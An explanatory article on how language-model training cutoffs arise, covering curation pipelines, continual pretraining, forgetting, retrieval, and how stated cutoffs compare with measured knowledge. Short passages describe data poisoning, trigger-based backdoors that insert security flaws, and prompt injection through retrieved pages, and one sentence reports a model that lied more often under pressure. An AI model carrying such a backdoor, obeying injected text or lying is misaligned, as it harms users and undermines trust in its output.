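# Training Cutoffs in Language Models, Synthetic Text and Data Poisoning

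## What is a training cutoff and how does web text become training data?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. The model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in that collection, so what the model has learned does not include later events.

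For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, adds that the company gathered some of the training data as late as 6 August. Suppose a user asks the model how many web pages Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web, collected in August 2026. From its training, the model can explain what Common Crawl is and how it works. It could even guess "about two billion", since the monthly totals have been close to that number all year. But the crawl began on 7 August, and the true count, 2.14 billion, first appeared on 24 August in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The model has to look up that number to give it reliably, and if it guesses instead, the answer may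 read just like a fact.

### Learning a page and looking it up

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. These numbers are random before training. Software splits the training text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Anthropic estimates on its model page *Claude Fable 5.1* that a million tokens come to roughly 555,000 words for its newer models. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the weights to make the token that did come next slightly more probable.

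Training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the actual token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it, given the tokens before it. The value is 4.6 for a token to which the model gave a 1% chance and 0.7 for one at 50%. After the update, only the small change in the weights remains of the passage, although a model can memorise passages that appear many times in the training data.

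Developers do most of the training in the first stage, pretraining. In post-training, they use worked examples, human preferences and automatically graded tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant. The web matters mostly for pretraining, which uses far more text than the later stages. For the model family Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage that concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering.

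Olmo 3 is also unusual in how much of this anyone can inspect. Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, mostly run them on their own servers and keep the weights private. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, but usually not the training text. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) also released the training text, the code and the intermediate versions of the model. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) remark in *The FineWeb Datasets* that developers often treat their methods for preparing training text as trade secrets. Most public detail therefore comes from open projects, and frontier developers may do some things differently.

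In retrieval, software around the model fetches text when a user asks a question and places it in the model's input, next to the question. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, enough for many web pages. The model uses the fetched text to compose its answer, but its weights don't change, so the software has to fetch the page again if another user asks the same question an hour later. Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that an organisation's administrator can switch web search off, and a model without it has to rely on its weights alone.

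The difference matters for safety as well as accuracy. A page in the training text can affect every conversation with the model until the developer retires it, while a retrieved page affects the task it was retrieved for. An attacker can mislead a model through retrieval by hiding instructions in a page, which is called prompt injection. Common Crawl found a few examples in 584,107 of the "llms.txt" files that websites publish for language models to read. Changing the training cutoff can't keep such pages out, because the model reads them after training.

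### One page's route into the training text

Suppose a small canal museum publishes a web page about its restored lock on 1 August 2026. Before a future model can learn from that page, a crawler must find it. A crawler is a program that follows links and downloads what it reaches. OpenAI runs one called GPTBot, and Anthropic runs ClaudeBot. Both companies say their crawlers respect robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away. Large-scale crawling is expensive, so many developers start with text from Common Crawl instead, which OpenAI also uses.

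Common Crawl has archived web pages since 2007 and now publishes a dated snapshot about once a month. The August 2026 snapshot holds pages from 40.2 million hosts, which is a lot of the web but far from all of it, so the museum's site may not be included. About 0.7 billion of the snapshot's 2.14 billion addresses were new to the archive, and the crawler had visited the rest before. A snapshot's date shows when the crawler fetched a page, but the text on that page may be fifteen years older.

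At this step, a developer sets the cutoff for web text by choosing which snapshots to use. Nothing newer than the last snapshot can get in. The model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which appeared in April 2026, used Common Crawl data up to October 2025. *CuraWeb* (2026), a training dataset from July 2026, draws on snapshots from 2013 to 2024. The museum's page could not be in either dataset, however good it is. The later steps of the curation pipeline, which turns crawled pages into training text, delete or repeat pages but don't change the cutoff.

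Suppose the museum's page is in the August snapshot and a developer picks it. Common Crawl has stored the page's raw code, including its menus, cookie notice and footer, so the readable text must be extracted. This removes the navigation bar and keeps the paragraphs about the lock. Common Crawl also offers a ready-made text version, but the company Hugging Face chose not to use it when building FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset drawn from 96 snapshots. Its web report *FineWeb* compares the two methods on a single snapshot from 2019. The ready-made text came to about 254 billion tokens, while Hugging Face's own extraction from the raw pages gave about 200 billion. Many of the extra tokens were menus and other boilerplate.

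Penedo and colleagues then removed adult sites with a blocklist and kept only pages that a language classifier scored at least 0.65 for English. They also removed text that was too repetitive or otherwise looked like junk. Roughly 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots survived these filters. The team later added rules from C4, an older dataset, including one that discards any document containing a curly bracket, because curly brackets tend to indicate computer code. They left out C4's rule against lines without closing punctuation, which alone would have deleted around 30% of all tokens.

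Newer pipelines rely more on models to judge text. The JoyAI-LLM Flash team adapted existing language models to score pages for quality, and Hugging Face used a classifier to select the most educational 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb. Rule-based and model-based filters both select text by its characteristics. FineWeb's rules don't check whether the dates on a museum's page are correct or whether a person wrote the page.

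Deduplication comes next, since the web is full of copies. The simplest method computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. In *CuraWeb* this step alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Exact fingerprints miss near-copies, though, such as a tourism site that lifts the museum's text and changes the first sentence. For these Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers from them, in 14 groups of eight. The chance that two documents agree on any one number is equal to their similarity, s. They agree on all eight numbers in a group with probability s⁸, and on at least one complete group with probability

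1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

One complete match is enough for the software to treat the documents as duplicates. It catches 77% of page pairs with a similarity of 0.75 and 98.8% of those with a similarity of 0.85. The software keeps one page from each cluster at random, so it might well keep the tourism site's version.

Hugging Face first ran deduplication across all 96 snapshots together. This left only 4 trillion tokens and removed more than 90% of the text from the oldest snapshots. When the team read samples from one of these, the text it had kept contained more adverts and keyword lists than the text it had removed. The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens before the final filters. As a result, a page that stays unchanged on the web for years can enter the dataset once for every snapshot that captured it. This gives extra weight to old, stable text, and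 would do the same for planted text that stayed online long enough.

In the last step before training, developers mix web text with books, code, scientific papers and other sources. They choose the proportions and may repeat material they rate highly. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sampled a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of about 9 trillion cleaned tokens. Each source has its own end date, which a single cutoff date doesn't show. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own crawl stopped in about May 2026, although other data ran into August. Anthropic also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which it defines as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable" and which can be earlier than the training cutoff.

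The model then trains on the mix, typically passing over it once or a few times. If the museum's page has made it this far and is 500 tokens long, it makes up about one part in 12 billion of a mix the size of Olmo 3's. Whether a single page, or even a few hundred, could make any difference to the finished model depends a good deal on what the pages contain.

### Two worries about recent web text

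Synthetic text is any text that a language model has produced. Some of it is on the web, often without a label, and crawlers collect it along with everything else. We call this AI-written web text. Developers also generate and select synthetic text specifically for training, which is deliberate synthetic data. For instance, OpenAI used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to write training material for GPT-6 Astra.

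The worry about AI-written web text is that each generation of models will learn from the previous one's output, including its errors and blandness, and lose quality or variety. Researchers call this model collapse, though their definitions vary. The training cutoff matters here because AI-written pages were scarce before chatbots came into wide use in late 2022. A web snapshot from 2021 doesn't change after the crawl, so a developer who uses no later pages avoids nearly all AI-written web text without having to detect it. The developer can still deliberately add any amount of AI-generated text to the corpus, even if all its web pages date from 2021.

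Data poisoning means placing text in a training corpus to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker might want the model to repeat a false claim or favour a product. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might write secure code unless the prompt contains an odd phrase, in which case it adds a security flaw. Since ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase, the developer may never see the behaviour.

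A cutoff gives less certain protection against poisoning than against AI-written text. It keeps out everything an attacker publishes after the chosen date, but poisoning doesn't depend on chatbots, and people have tried to mislead readers for as long as the web has existed. Text aimed specifically at language models is presumably recent, which is the best argument for an early date. Anything an attacker published before that date can remain in the training data, possibly once per snapshot.

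Choosing an early cutoff because of both worries has drawbacks. A model with a 2021 cutoff has learned nothing about later science, software, law or news, and its developer has fewer tokens to train on. Retrieval can fill many of the gaps, but it draws on the same recent web that the early cutoff was meant to avoid. The model reads those pages while it works, although they don't change its weights.

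## Why is the cutoff a fixed date?

The cutoff is fixed because developers collect text up to some date, train a model on it, test the result and release weights that then stay the same. They could in principle keep training the model on each day's new web pages, which would move the cutoff forward a day at a time. The reasons they don't are practical, and the hardest to get around is that a model tends to lose some of its older knowledge when it is trained further on new text.

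### A moving corpus is hard to clean and mix

Most steps of the curation pipeline work on the collection as a whole. Software can recognise the canal museum's page as a duplicate only by comparing it with other pages, and a developer who wants code to make up a tenth of the mix must know how much other text there is. If new pages arrived during training, the developer would have to deduplicate them against the old ones and recalculate the proportions. Developers also like to try several mixes on small models before paying for the large run, and these trials are a poor guide if the mix keeps changing.

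*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study of month-by-month training, simulated a developer who receives one Common Crawl snapshot at a time, so no step could use pages from a later month. That ruled out the classifier that normally picks the best pages in the pipeline the researchers had borrowed, because it had been trained on text from every month. They also removed duplicates only within each month. When software compares new months with old ones, it may delete corrections, because a page with two corrected facts and otherwise identical text looks like a near-copy.

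Developers also choose a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, before training starts. Its vocabulary reflects the text of that time, so it may split the name of a later product into several tokens. Li and colleagues used the same tokenizer for all eleven years of their text and left open whether updating it would help.

### A training run has a planned end

The learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the weights is. Developers raise it quickly at the start and then lower it, so that the model learns fast early on and settles towards the end. A common choice is the cosine schedule. Leaving out the short warm-up, and assuming that the rate falls all the way to zero, the rate at step t is

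η(t) = ½ η_max (1 + cos(πt/T)),

where η_max is the highest rate and T is the total number of steps. Halfway through, the rate is half its maximum, and after 90% of the steps it is down to 2.4%. Because T appears in the formula, the developer has to decide how long the run will be before it starts. Pages that turned up near the end would hardly change the weights.

To train the model on pages that arrive after training ends, the developer has to raise the learning rate again, which disturbs what the model has already learned. For monthly updates, Li and colleagues found that the best peak rate was 30 times smaller than in the initial training. Higher rates made the results worse on every measure. Lower rates preserved more of the older knowledge, but the model learned less from the new month. Models still forgot a good deal under two other methods the team tried, which don't need T in advance.

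The other option is to start again from random weights with a larger corpus, which is expensive. OpenAI says the training text for GPT-6 Astra exceeds 10 trillion tokens. In the Apple study, a month of filtered English web text came to between 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. If a developer restarted a run of that size just to add one such month, at least 95% of the training text would be text the previous model had already been trained on. Developers do occasionally start again when they want to change more than the cutoff date. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model.

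### Catastrophic forgetting

The same weights in a model help to produce many different answers, and the training loss measures error only on the text in the current batch. An update that improves the prediction of a 2026 news story can therefore worsen the prediction of a 2015 one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) lists reasoning, robustness and safety behaviour among the other things that further training can degrade.

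The usual remedy is replay, mixing old text in with the new. Li and colleagues tested it on 114 Common Crawl snapshots with models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each model first trained on 110 billion tokens from the May 2013 snapshot, then on the later months one at a time, up to July 2024. For comparison, the team trained seven models from scratch, with cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the months up to its cutoff.

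They measured the damage with the training loss, the average of −log p. For each updated model and each month of unseen test pages, they subtracted the loss of the last from-scratch model, which had trained on all the months. A positive score means the updated model predicts those pages worse. Without replay, the 3-billion-parameter model that trained on 440 billion tokens scored 0.082 on pages from earlier months, which means it gave the correct next token about 8% less probability, as a geometric average, than the from-scratch model did. A penalty on changing important weights reduced the score to 0.055. Another penalty, on outputs that differed from those of the previous month's version, made no difference.

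Replay almost eliminated the forgetting. In the best compromise, half of each month's tokens came from the new snapshot and half came equally from all the earlier ones, while the peak learning rate fell from month to month. The score on older pages was then −0.002. On pages from the current month it was 0.016, compared with −0.011 without replay, so the model retained more old material but learned slightly less new material. Giving every month an equal share worked less well, because by the 114th month the newest snapshot gets less than 1% of the tokens and the model falls behind on current text.

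The updated model roughly matched the series of seven from-scratch models, which together used 2.6 times as many tokens (1.16 trillion). This is a saving for anyone who wants an up-to-date model every couple of years. But the updated model had seen twice as many tokens as the largest of the seven. When Li and colleagues cut its total to 220 billion tokens to match, the same recipe left it 0.025 behind on older pages. A developer who wants the best model on one date, and can pay for it, still has reason to train from scratch.

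Replay improved predictions of mathematics questions and of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995. But it worsened predictions for PyTorch, a library from 2016, and for the programming site Stack Overflow, where older text is more often out of date. No method beat retraining on everything, though on 22 general tests the best updated model scored 50.1 and the last model trained from scratch scored 50.6. These results come from models far smaller than GPT-6 Astra.

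### Updating models that already exist

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studied a more common situation, updating a finished model. The team trained six open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, each on about 6 billion tokens of educational web text from snapshots taken after its cutoff. The runs fitted on one machine with eight graphics processors. The team then asked the models true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news.

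Five of the six models improved on events after the cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gained 0.09, while the smallest Llama got slightly worse. More surprisingly, five of the six also improved on events before the cutoff, by 0.027 on average. Average scores on thirteen general tests changed by less than 0.01. Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to how Common Crawl works. Only 30–40% of the addresses in the snapshots they used were new to the archive, so the "new" text already contained plenty of replay of older text.

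Individual answers changed more than the averages show, though. On true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, the larger OLMo 2 gained correct answers on 26.0% of the questions and lost them on 9.3%. Across 191 comparisons with different models and settings, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of those changes must be due to luck, since random guessing gets about half of all true-or-false questions right. The changes were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the same model gained correct answers on 7.8% and lost them on 5.7%. Even so, a company that had tested its product on a thousand questions could not assume that the correct answers would stay correct after an update.

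The models with the most previous training for their size tended to gain least. Öncel and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, and Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. If the pattern holds more widely, heavily trained models could gain less from monthly updates, but nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model.

Researchers are now trying to choose more carefully which text to replay. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures during training which sources the model is forgetting and replays more of those. This method matched or beat carefully tuned fixed mixtures. *When to Review* (2026) borrows the idea of spaced repetition from flashcard programs and schedules individual examples for review. Replay also seems to work better when it covers more facts. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), such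 replay led to noticeably less forgetting than the same amount of text about fewer facts. All these methods assume that the developer still has the old text or can have the model generate a substitute, which isn't always true, for instance when rights to the text have run out.

### Tests apply to one set of weights

Before releasing a model, a developer tests its abilities and behavior, and the results apply to the weights tested. Results can differ even between closely related models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted-access counterpart of Claude Fable 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to lie. A developer can detect a change like that only by testing again.

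When a model changes, its developer has to judge how much safety testing to repeat, and if the model changed every day, the developer would have to make that judgement every day. The model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) compares that model with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it builds on. The newer model did 0.4 percentage points better on the main automated test of text safety and 5.4 points worse on the multilingual one. Reviewers read the flagged answers and judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. For the most dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind relied on its tests of 3.7 Flash, reasoning that the newer model had no meaningful new abilities in those areas.

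After a pretrained model is updated, it still needs post-training to become an assistant. Öncel and colleagues put two updated models through the same post-training as the originals. Most of the new knowledge survived, but a final stage based on human preferences helped one model and slightly hurt the other. Businesses that build on a model also want its behaviour to stay consistent, so OpenAI offers them fixed versions, called "snapshots", to keep their programs working as before.

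The developer of an open-weight model can't change the cutoff of copies that people have already downloaded. Copies of Llama 3.1 are on computers that Meta doesn't control, and every unmodified copy still has a cutoff of December 2023. Meta can publish a successor, and the owner of a copy can train it further, but neither changes anybody else's copy. Similarly, if someone finds a backdoor in published weights, the developer can only ask people to stop using them.

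### Retrieval removes much of the need

Most people who ask about last week's news want a correct answer and don't mind whether it comes from the model's weights. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, using three models with about 7 billion parameters and cutoffs before 2024. With help from other models, they wrote more than 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024, based on Wikipedia, that each required combining several facts.

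The three models got 28–33% of the questions right without help, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Further training on the Wikipedia text raised this to 32–39%. When software instead searched the same text and put the four most relevant passages in front of the question, the models got 65–75%. The best scores, 81–88%, came from training on example questions and answers about the same events, which is hard to do for news that nobody has written questions about yet.

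The comparison probably overstates retrieval's advantage. The search covered a small, clean collection that was sure to contain the answer, whereas the open web is large and messy. Yang and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, at rank 16 (a measure of the set's size). Öncel and colleagues found this technique as good as full training at rank 128 or more. A more thorough update might have closed some of the gap, though more than 30 points is a lot to close.

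Retrieval is also easier to maintain. An operator can correct a page in a searchable collection in minutes and can see which page an answer came from, while *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge in the weights is expensive to update and hard to trace. But the model often has to decide to search, and *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) observes that it often fails to do so when it knows enough about a subject to give a confident wrong answer. A newer cutoff still helps because a model trained on text about a new software version is more likely to look up its details. When search works, though, a model whose knowledge is six months old is tolerable, and the developer can wait for the next large training run.

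### One model, several dates

GPT-6 Astra shows how many dates a single model can have. Besides the knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 and the data from as late as 6 August, OpenAI gives a period of web crawling, approximately March 2013 to May 2026, and an EU release date, 3 September. (The company was founded in December 2015, so presumably the earliest pages came from somebody else's archive.)

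The August date is the latest on which OpenAI acquired any training data. Besides web pages, the data included conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, examples that the company had paid professionals to write, and material generated by other models. Some of this material, such as an example of a well-made spreadsheet, contains no news even if it dates from August. OpenAI doesn't say which data came last, but four weeks is very little time to pretrain, test and release a model of this size, so the latest additions probably went into post-training. 30 April is therefore a better guide to what the model knows about the world, and it probably knows little about July.

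Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, has two official dates. Anthropic's model documentation gives February 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff, while its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. The date for Gemini 3.8 Flash depends on the subject. Google DeepMind states a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. This could be because the company pretrained the family on text up to January 2025 and later added newer text on selected subjects, but the model card doesn't explain it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the card for an earlier version, gave March 2026 without this warning.

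Developers' pages can also be wrong or at least confusing. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page lists a cutoff of 1 December 2023 but also offers versions of the model from March and June of that year, so the date can't belong to the original GPT-4. *OpenAI: GPT-4*, a listing by the model marketplace OpenRouter, gives 30 September 2021. That date is at least possible, and the table below uses it for lack of a better source.

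The other cutoffs for closed models come from the developers, in sources that include OpenAI's *GPT-5* page and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index gives the date for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The release date of Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the 11 November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, by the research group Epoch AI. The open-weight models are older, and Öncel and colleagues looked up their cutoffs. If a source gives only the month of a cutoff, the gap starts at the end of that month.

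| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap in months | Source of cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30 September 2021 | 14 March 2023 | 17 | OpenRouter |
| GPT-5 | 30 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 10 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 | Anthropic |
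| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (some domains January 2025) | 2 September 2026 | 5 (19) | Google DeepMind |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | December 2023 | 23 July 2024 | 7 | Öncel and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 1B (open) | August 2024 | 12 March 2025 | 6 | Öncel and colleagues |
| Qwen3 (open) | none published | April 2025 | unknown | Öncel and colleagues |

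The gap between OpenAI's training cutoffs and its model releases has shrunk from about a year and a half to four months. Training and testing alone could account for a gap of several months, so it need not mean, as some people have suggested, that developers held their cutoffs back for fear of AI-written text.

A new release doesn't always have a new cutoff. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same cutoff as Fable 5.1, which came out two months earlier. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the newer model scored 49.1% on the programming test FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, so the improvement didn't require training on later news.

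## Does the stated cutoff match what a model knows?

The stated cutoff only roughly matches what a model knows. It describes the text that a developer collected, and a model may know far less about the last months that text covers than about earlier years. A model may also give an outdated fact even though its training data included a newer version of the same page. Researchers therefore measure effective cutoffs, which are the dates that a model's knowledge of particular sources or subjects corresponds to. In published tests, these range from nearly four years before the stated cutoff to four months after it.

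### Finding the version a model predicts best

Wikipedia suits this kind of test because it keeps past versions of its pages. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the first 512 tokens of each version through a model and calculated its perplexity, exp(L), where L is the same average of −log p that training lowers. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The team averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

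Suppose a page described a canal lock as "derelict" until 2020, when an edit changed the word to "restored". A model trained mostly on the older version would assign "derelict" a higher probability than "restored", so the older version would have the lower perplexity. One page is weak evidence, but the averages were already stable with 100 pages.

The models in the study are now outdated. Three early open models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, best predicted Wikipedia text from March 2020. Their training dataset, the Pile, included three copies of Wikipedia from that month. RedPajama's training data included a direct copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. FalconRW's developers removed wikipedia.org from its training data, but the model still had an effective cutoff of around January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

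Because the training text of these models was public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. They searched nearly 4 trillion tokens for copies of the Wikipedia pages and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. New crawls contained a lot of old text. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 included Wikipedia text dating back to 2016, and over 80% of the copies in RedPajama's data matched versions from before 2023.

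Deduplication should have removed many of these copies, but it missed versions that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The old versions therefore appeared many times, while the 2023 copy typically appeared once. Duplicates can also help if the developer chooses them to keep the effective cutoff later. When Pythia's developers trained a version on a deduplicated Pile, which lacked the two extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

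The cutoff estimated from New York Times articles matched the expected date. Perplexity rose for articles from early 2020, when the Pile's web data ended. The large errors seem to affect mainly pages that change over time, such as an encyclopedia entry or a tax guide.

The method needs the probability of every token, which developers of closed models rarely provide. Even where the team could apply the method to closed models, they couldn't check the result against the training text, as Marone points out in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo.

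### Do recent events suffer from a lack of time?

A third possible cause is that people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. A month-old court ruling has a few news stories about it, while one from 2022 also has commentaries, later cases that cite it and an encyclopedia entry. A model that finishes training in 2026 would then have been trained on much less text about the spring of that year than a model trained later. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

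For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about economic policy, industries and market prices in China and the United States. They fitted each model's monthly scores with a high level, followed by a straight decline and then a low level. The decline ran from October 2025 to June 2026 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and from November 2025 to June 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Either thin coverage of recent months or a developer's decision to use fewer recent snapshots would produce a decline like this, and the test can't distinguish between them.

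*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found that the performance of every model it tested declined faster after about September 2021. This suggests that time is not the whole explanation, since the weak period would otherwise move forward with each new cutoff. The paper proposes that training corpora contain too much text from before that date, and that more websites began to block crawlers after ChatGPT appeared.

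*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) found another shared date. It tested 35 models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, graded the answers from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find sudden drops in the scores. For eleven models from nine developers, the first drop came on 19 or 26 February 2023, although their last drops ranged from September 2023 to January 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 does not reflect the lower scores for the preceding 22 months.

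To explain the February drop, Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers may have done the main training on text up to early 2023 and then added selected newer material. Shared datasets such as RefinedWeb, which ends in February 2023, could also contribute. Harder questions probably aren't the cause, because Grok 3 and Grok 4 kept scoring well until late 2024.

### The two dates of Claude Haiku 4.5

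Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025, five months before its training data ends. InfoQ (2025) reports that the public internet data ended in February. The rest came from third parties, paid contractors, users who had opted in and Anthropic. Some of it probably dates from as late as July and, like GPT-6 Astra's latest data, may not contain any news.

Tests support the earlier date. In *FinCutBench*, the model correctly answered 37.0% of the questions about January 2025 and 27.2% of those about February, when guessing would give 25%. *FinCutBench* therefore estimates that the model's knowledge ends in February, but the estimate is imprecise. When Li, Wan and colleagues resampled the questions many times, most estimates fell between July 2024 and April 2025. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) used a different test and estimated October 2024. Anyone relying on the July date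 on Anthropic's help page would expect at least five months of knowledge that the model mostly lacks.

Anthropic gives June 2026 as both the reliable and the training cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, and the two dates also coincide for Claude Haiku 5.5. Matching dates do not mean that a model knows June as well as it knows the previous summer. *FinCutBench* also puts Haiku 5.5's boundary in June 2026, but that boundary is the first month at the bottom of the decline, so by June the model had already lost most of its advantage on the benchmark's questions. A cautious user would treat its financial knowledge as solid only until about October 2025.

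### What newer measurements change

Researchers mostly test closed models by asking questions tied to specific dates and looking for the date after which the answers get worse. The table compares some of the results with the developers' stated cutoffs.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | September 2023 (news) | Pęzik and colleagues |
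| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 (news) | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable) | October 2024 (markets) | Jia |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable) | February 2025 (finance) | Li, Wan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 (markets) | Jia |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 (finance) | Li, Wan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 (finance) | Li, Wan and colleagues |
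| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 (finance) | Li, Wan and colleagues |

The gaps between stated and measured cutoffs are now months, whereas *Dated Data* found gaps of years. OpenAI's two most recent stated cutoffs in the table seem to be earlier than what the models know, which is consistent with the company's disclosure that some of GPT-6 Astra's training data dates from as late as August. A cutoff can also be estimated when the developer does not state one, as with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, whose estimated cutoff is March 2026.

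The tests disagree about the direction of the error, though. Jia could compare seven models with official dates, and the estimated cutoff was three to eight months early for five of them. In *FinCutBench*, no model's estimated cutoff was early. This is probably partly because the tests measure different points in the same gradual decline in knowledge. Jia gave a model only a date, asked 20 times for the outcome that followed, and took the last month in which the model still recalled an outcome in more than a tenth of its answers. A model reluctant to answer may look ignorant in such a test, whereas Li, Wan and colleagues made the models choose an option.

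That reluctance can be extreme. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 53.8% of questions about January to September 2026 when it had to choose an answer. When the team added "I don't know" as an option, the model chose it 96.4% of the time. Anyone who used only the second version would conclude that the model knew almost nothing about 2026.

The results also varied by subject. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy clearly declined only on questions about economic policy. On the other three kinds of question, which covered industries and market prices, its accuracy did not detectably decline between September 2025 and September 2026. The model probably knew little about those subjects to begin with, since its overall accuracy was only around 35%. This fits Google DeepMind's warning that the model's knowledge may end earlier in some domains.

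A model can learn a new fact and still prefer the old one, so none of these tests repeats what Cheng and colleagues did. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested for this preference using a 2025 reform that redrew Vietnam's administrative map. Twelve of the 16 models still gave only the old answer to 89–100% of plainly worded questions about changes they had demonstrably learned. Naming the reform in the question could bring out the new fact. The models may default to the old map because so much text describes it, though the study didn't examine any training data. A recent cutoff is little help to a user who types in an old address if the model answers from the old map.

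### Why a model may give the wrong date for itself

A model has no record of when its training text ended. If a user asks for its cutoff, it gives a probable answer, as it does for any other question. Pretraining text about cutoffs mostly describes earlier models, since people wrote it before the new model came out. Many web pages quote ChatGPT's old statement that its knowledge ended in September 2021, and developers may also train on the output of earlier models. Thin coverage of the final months could make the cutoff seem even earlier.

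If this explanation is right, models that get their cutoff wrong should mostly give a date that is too early, and they do. Pęzik and colleagues list both the developer's date and the model's own answer for 23 models. Seventeen models gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same date and none gave a later one.

The clearest case is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It gave its cutoff as September 2021, which is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The cutoff OpenAI stated for gpt-oss-120b was almost three years later, and the measured cutoff was two years later. The match with GPT-3.5 suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model picked up the date from text by or about GPT-3.5. Pęzik and colleagues mention very cautious post-training as another possible explanation.

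A developer can correct a model's stated cutoff by teaching it the date in post-training or by including the date in the instructions that precede each conversation. The model can then repeat the official date without knowing any more about the period before it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rates. Llama 3.3 70B correctly gave Meta's official date, December 2023. But its accuracy fell to the level of guessing on facts from after mid-2021, and it still claimed to know the answers for facts up to early 2023.

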